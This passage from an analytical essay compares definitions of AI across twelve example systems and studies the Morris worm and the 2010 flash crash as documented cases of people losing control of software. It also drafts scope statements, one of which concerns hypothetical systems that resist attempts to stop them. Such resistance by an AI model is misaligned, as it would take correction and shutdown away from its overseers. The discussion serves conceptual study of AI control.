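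- **EU inference:** it meets Article 3(1) of the AI Act as the European Commission interprets it.
- **Wang's adaptation:** it learns from its own experience while in use, accepts new kinds of task, and copes with too little knowledge and time.
- **Superintelligence threshold:** it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

### The results

A question mark means that a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

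| System | Human-likeness | Rational agent | EU inference | Wang's adaptation | Superintelligence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spreadsheet | No | No? | No | No | No |
| Minimax chess program | No | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Morris worm (1988) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flash crash trading programs (2010) | No | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Medical expert system | No | Yes | Yes? | No | No |
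| Recommender | No | Yes | Yes | No? | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Team of agents | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Company | No? | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No |
| Superintelligence | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Number included** | **4** | **11** | **6** | **4** | **1** |
| **Lowest and highest possible** | 2–5 | 10–12 | 5–9 | 1–6 | 1 |

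Ten of the twelve systems in the table count as AI under some definitions but not others. All five definitions exclude the spreadsheet and include the superintelligence. Much of the variation comes from the rational-agent column, which includes almost everything. Without that column, the results still vary for six systems: the expert system, the recommender, the chatbot, the coding agent, the team and the company.

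Human-likeness and Wang's adaptation definition each include four of the twelve systems, but they share only three. The fourth is a chatbot under human-likeness and a company under Wang's definition.

Some of the disputed answers depend on how strictly one reads the condition. A superintelligence could presumably pass for a person if it tried, so it meets the condition if what matters is what a system *could* do, but it might not if what matters is what the system actually *does*. The team and the company could each choose a member to do the typing. Any of the team's thirty agents could do it, so it seems fair to credit the team, but the company's typist would be a human being, whom we would already expect to pass for one.

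The spreadsheet is harder to exclude from the rational agents than it looks. It takes in typed numbers and displays totals, and if displaying a total is an action, every program that displays output is an agent. The table excludes the spreadsheet but includes the chatbot, which also only displays text, on the ground that the chatbot's text is a reply that may change what somebody does next. This distinction is weak, because a spreadsheet's totals also change what accountants do.

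Three of the doubtful answers in the EU column are due to ambiguous wording or missing information. The law and its guidelines can be read either way on chess programs and expert systems. In the flash crash, the mutual fund's program followed a hand-written rule, but other firms kept their programs secret, and some of those may have learned from data. The recommender gets a firm yes only because it learned from clicks. The European Commission accepts that some recommenders, which rely on fixed rules and limited data, are not AI.

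The company's place in that column is odder, because the Commission counts biological or organic systems as machines "so long as they provide computational capacity". It was presumably thinking of computers made from living cells, but clerks doing sums also provide computational capacity. A better reason for answering no is that the Commission requires AI systems to be "based on machine operations".

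In Wang's column, the recommender keeps learning but does only one kind of task, and the chatbot adjusts to its user but retains nothing afterward. The coding agent adapts through its notes if we assess the whole system, but not if we assess only the model.

### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poor the security of computer networks was. A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself from one machine to another. According to the appeal court's decision in his criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention.

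Several copies of the worm on one computer would slow the computer down and reveal the infection. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally left it alone if it did. Morris realised that programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He expected the extra copies to do little harm because people usually shut their computers down every week or two, which would kill the worm.

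He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. If copies elsewhere check an infected machine 70 times between shutdowns, the machine collects ten extra copies, which may be bearable. With 7,000 checks, it collects a thousand. Each extra copy also looks for other machines to infect, which leads to more checks and therefore still more copies.

Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford 1991) describes machines so loaded with copies of the worm that they could do nothing else. *Computer Security* (GAO 1989), a review for the United States Congress, found that within hours the worm had infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the network.

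When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at Berkeley had worked out some temporary measures by 5 a.m. the next day, but many sites had cut themselves off from the network to keep the worm out, which also slowed the spread of the advice. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, although GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made it much more destructive.

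Morris wrote the worm, so he understood it far better than anyone understands a neural network, but he still couldn't monitor, correct or stop it. The worm didn't learn or plan. Morris had designed its defence against false answers, and it blocked his message only because its traffic had filled the network. A definition of AI that requires the ability to plan around attempts to stop it therefore excludes the worm, even though two such attempts failed.

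On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he had meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit held that it only had to prove he had meant to get into the computers without authorisation. The ruling left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling on bad economic news from Europe, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini contract is a standardised bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the official investigation, which found that the program's only rule was to target sales of 9% of the total number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the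 price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using people as well as programs that took price into account.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and rarely hold much for long. These firms soon tried to sell too. When other buyers became scarce, they passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves, and in about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If others trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of that volume would sell 900 in the next. If the traders pass those contracts around a second time, the volume doubles to 20,000 and the program would sell 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

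Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculated that the contract's price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Some of these firms then stayed out of the market altogether. For some shares, the only quotes left were placeholders that firms had posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept. Many trades went through at a penny or less, or at prices as high as $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

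It is still uncertain how much the selling program contributed to the crash. The day after the official report came out, Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates futures trading, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. The *Journal of Finance* version of their paper adds that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell, so their programs were apparently doing what they did on any other day. It also mentions that the data company Nanex argues the mutual fund never submitted orders that would trade at once at the going price, while two researchers found that about half its orders were of that kind.

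Each firm could switch off its own program, and many did, but so many withdrew at once that hardly anyone was left to trade with. This matters for an analysis of control because people largely kept control of the machines, and their use of it made the outcome worse. The measure that helped most was the five-second pause, which was itself a simple automatic rule and applied to everyone trading the contract.

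Of the five definitions, only the rational-agent one clearly includes the worm and the trading programs, and it also includes the thermostat. The worm and the crash are worth studying to learn how people lose control of software, because both are well documented, which is rare in this subject. Arguably, neither was very serious, since the worm was mostly gone in two days and the crash lasted 36 minutes. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording, neither would count as a loss of control, because people regained control without extreme cost.

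### Whether a company is an artificial agent

There is a case for counting companies as artificial intelligence. People create them, usually for a stated purpose. A company takes in information through its accounts and market research, and acts through prices, contracts and lawsuits. It can outlive all its founders. Kenton and colleagues use a firm to illustrate what an agent is, and Chin and colleagues count companies among the entities that can set goals.

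Companies also raise something like a control problem. A tobacco company may go on selling cigarettes even if few of its staff would choose to do so on their own, and it may hire lawyers when a government tries to stop it. People have centuries of experience restraining companies with auditors, liability and competition law. An analysis of control that leaves companies out may lose the best available evidence about artificial agents that are more powerful than any one person.

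The main argument against including companies is that people make and carry out their decisions. Governments control companies largely by controlling those people. They can fine or imprison directors, or protect an employee who reports a crime, and these methods work because people fear prison and sometimes have a conscience. Their success with companies is therefore weak evidence that similar methods would work on a machine.

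Companies also can't copy their best engineer three hundred times overnight, and adding more people doesn't always add much ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. This example has limits, since companies can do things that no single person can, such as build an airliner.

It seems best to leave ordinary companies out of the definition and use them as a comparison, though this becomes harder as AI agents take over the work. One test is whether a company could still carry out a decision if all its human staff refused to. An ordinary company could not, but one whose agents wrote the contracts, set the prices and moved the money might. For the purposes of control, it would then count as a team of agents, even though it is legally a company.

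### Which error costs more

Suppose an author adopts the EU's definition and claims that people lose control only of machines that learn. The worm is a counterexample, because people lost control of it although it did not learn, but the EU's definition excludes it. Of the six systems the definition includes, five learned from data or presumably would, and nobody has lost control of the sixth, the expert system, so the claim appears to be true.

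Suppose another author uses the rational-agent definition and claims that AI works around attempts to correct it. The thermostat is an obvious counterexample, so the author can see what went wrong and limit the claim to systems that have several ways of reaching their goals. Including too much is therefore usually easier to fix than including too little, and an author who is unsure should probably start with a wide definition and narrow it.

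The advice has limits, though. A theory that has to hold for both thermostats and superintelligences may end up saying very little. Over-inclusion also makes counts misleading. A survey that used the rational-agent definition might find that people had full control of 99% of AI systems, but most of those systems would be thermostats.

An over-inclusive definition can do more harm in law than in philosophy. If a statute defines AI too widely, someone who writes chess programs may need legal advice, whereas a philosophical definition that is too wide mostly wastes the reader's time. Schuett derives the rule against over-inclusive legal definitions from the principle of proportionality, which forbids a law to go further than its purpose requires, and the rule against under-inclusive ones from the need for a law to be effective.

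### Three model scope statements

A scope statement tells readers which systems an analysis covers, which it leaves out, and why. For an argument about existential risk, it might read:

> This argument concerns artificial systems that can pursue an objective for weeks without approval, recognise and resist attempts to stop them, and outperform human experts in fields that would help them resist, such as computer security and persuasion. Several systems count as one if people would have to correct them together. The argument covers systems that nobody has built yet, however engineers build them. It excludes recommenders, chatbots without tools and companies run by people because they lack abilities the argument depends on, although they may do serious harm in other ways. It does not assume that people would fail to stop such a system.

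Of the twelve systems, this definition includes the superintelligence, provided it can act for long enough without approval. It may also include the coding agent and the team, depending on how capable they prove to be in testing. It excludes the worm because the worm couldn't recognise anything Morris had not foreseen.

A general theory of controlling machines needs a much wider scope:

> This theory covers any artificial system that keeps acting on its surroundings without anyone approving each step, whether or not it learned from data. Several systems count as one if people would have to correct them together. The theory excludes software whose output has no effect until a person acts on it, because that person can still refuse. It also excludes companies to the extent that people make their decisions. It uses the word "AI" only in examples.

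Seven of the twelve systems clearly qualify: the thermostat, the worm, the trading programs, the recommender, the coding agent, the team and the superintelligence. The chess program is a borderline case because its moves affect only the game, but its classification matters little. Leaving out the chatbot is more doubtful because a persuasive chatbot can act through its user. Including the thermostat is useful because a good theory should explain why it is so easy to control when the worm, also a fixed set of rules, was not.

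For a study of responsibility for automated decisions, what the software is used for matters more than how it works:

> This study concerns software that decides how an organisation treats a particular person, or whose advice staff accept almost every time. It covers hand-written rules, lookup tables and spreadsheets as well as trained models, because a refusal affects the applicant the same way whichever produced it. It leaves out decisions that staff make after weighing the software's advice, because responsibility for those is a more familiar question. The unit of analysis is the software together with the people who built, bought and use it.

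All three of the bank's loan programs fall within this scope. The spreadsheet failed all five definitions, but it also falls within the scope if a council uses it to work out who gets housing. The company has a different role in this study, as one of the parties that may be responsible. The statement leaves out whether anyone intended the result, and Morris's case is a good reason for that, since the court held him responsible for a crime without proof that he had meant to cause the loss. "Almost every time" is vague, and a real study would need a specific figure.

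### A checklist for another author's definition

1. Find the condition that a single system has to meet. If the author defines only a research field or intelligence in general, work out the condition and check that the author's examples meet it.
2. Decide whether the author is worried about control over machines or over outcomes, and whether the definition leaves out systems that threaten that kind of control.
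3. Try the definition on the Morris worm, a recommender and a coding agent. If it excludes one of them, look for the author's reason.
4. Apply the neutrality test by describing one system that fits the definition and is under control, and one that fits it and is not.
5. Check whether the definition is about a model, a system or a group, and whether the author's evidence is about the same unit.
6. Imagine a system that behaves identically but that engineers built in another way or have used for thirty years. If it no longer counts as AI, ask whether the argument needs that difference.
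7. Write the definition out in full wherever "AI" appears in the premises and the evidence, and see whether each sentence is still true.
8. Look for the property that the argument really depends on. If the definition doesn't mention it, the conclusion may hold for only some of the systems the author calls AI.
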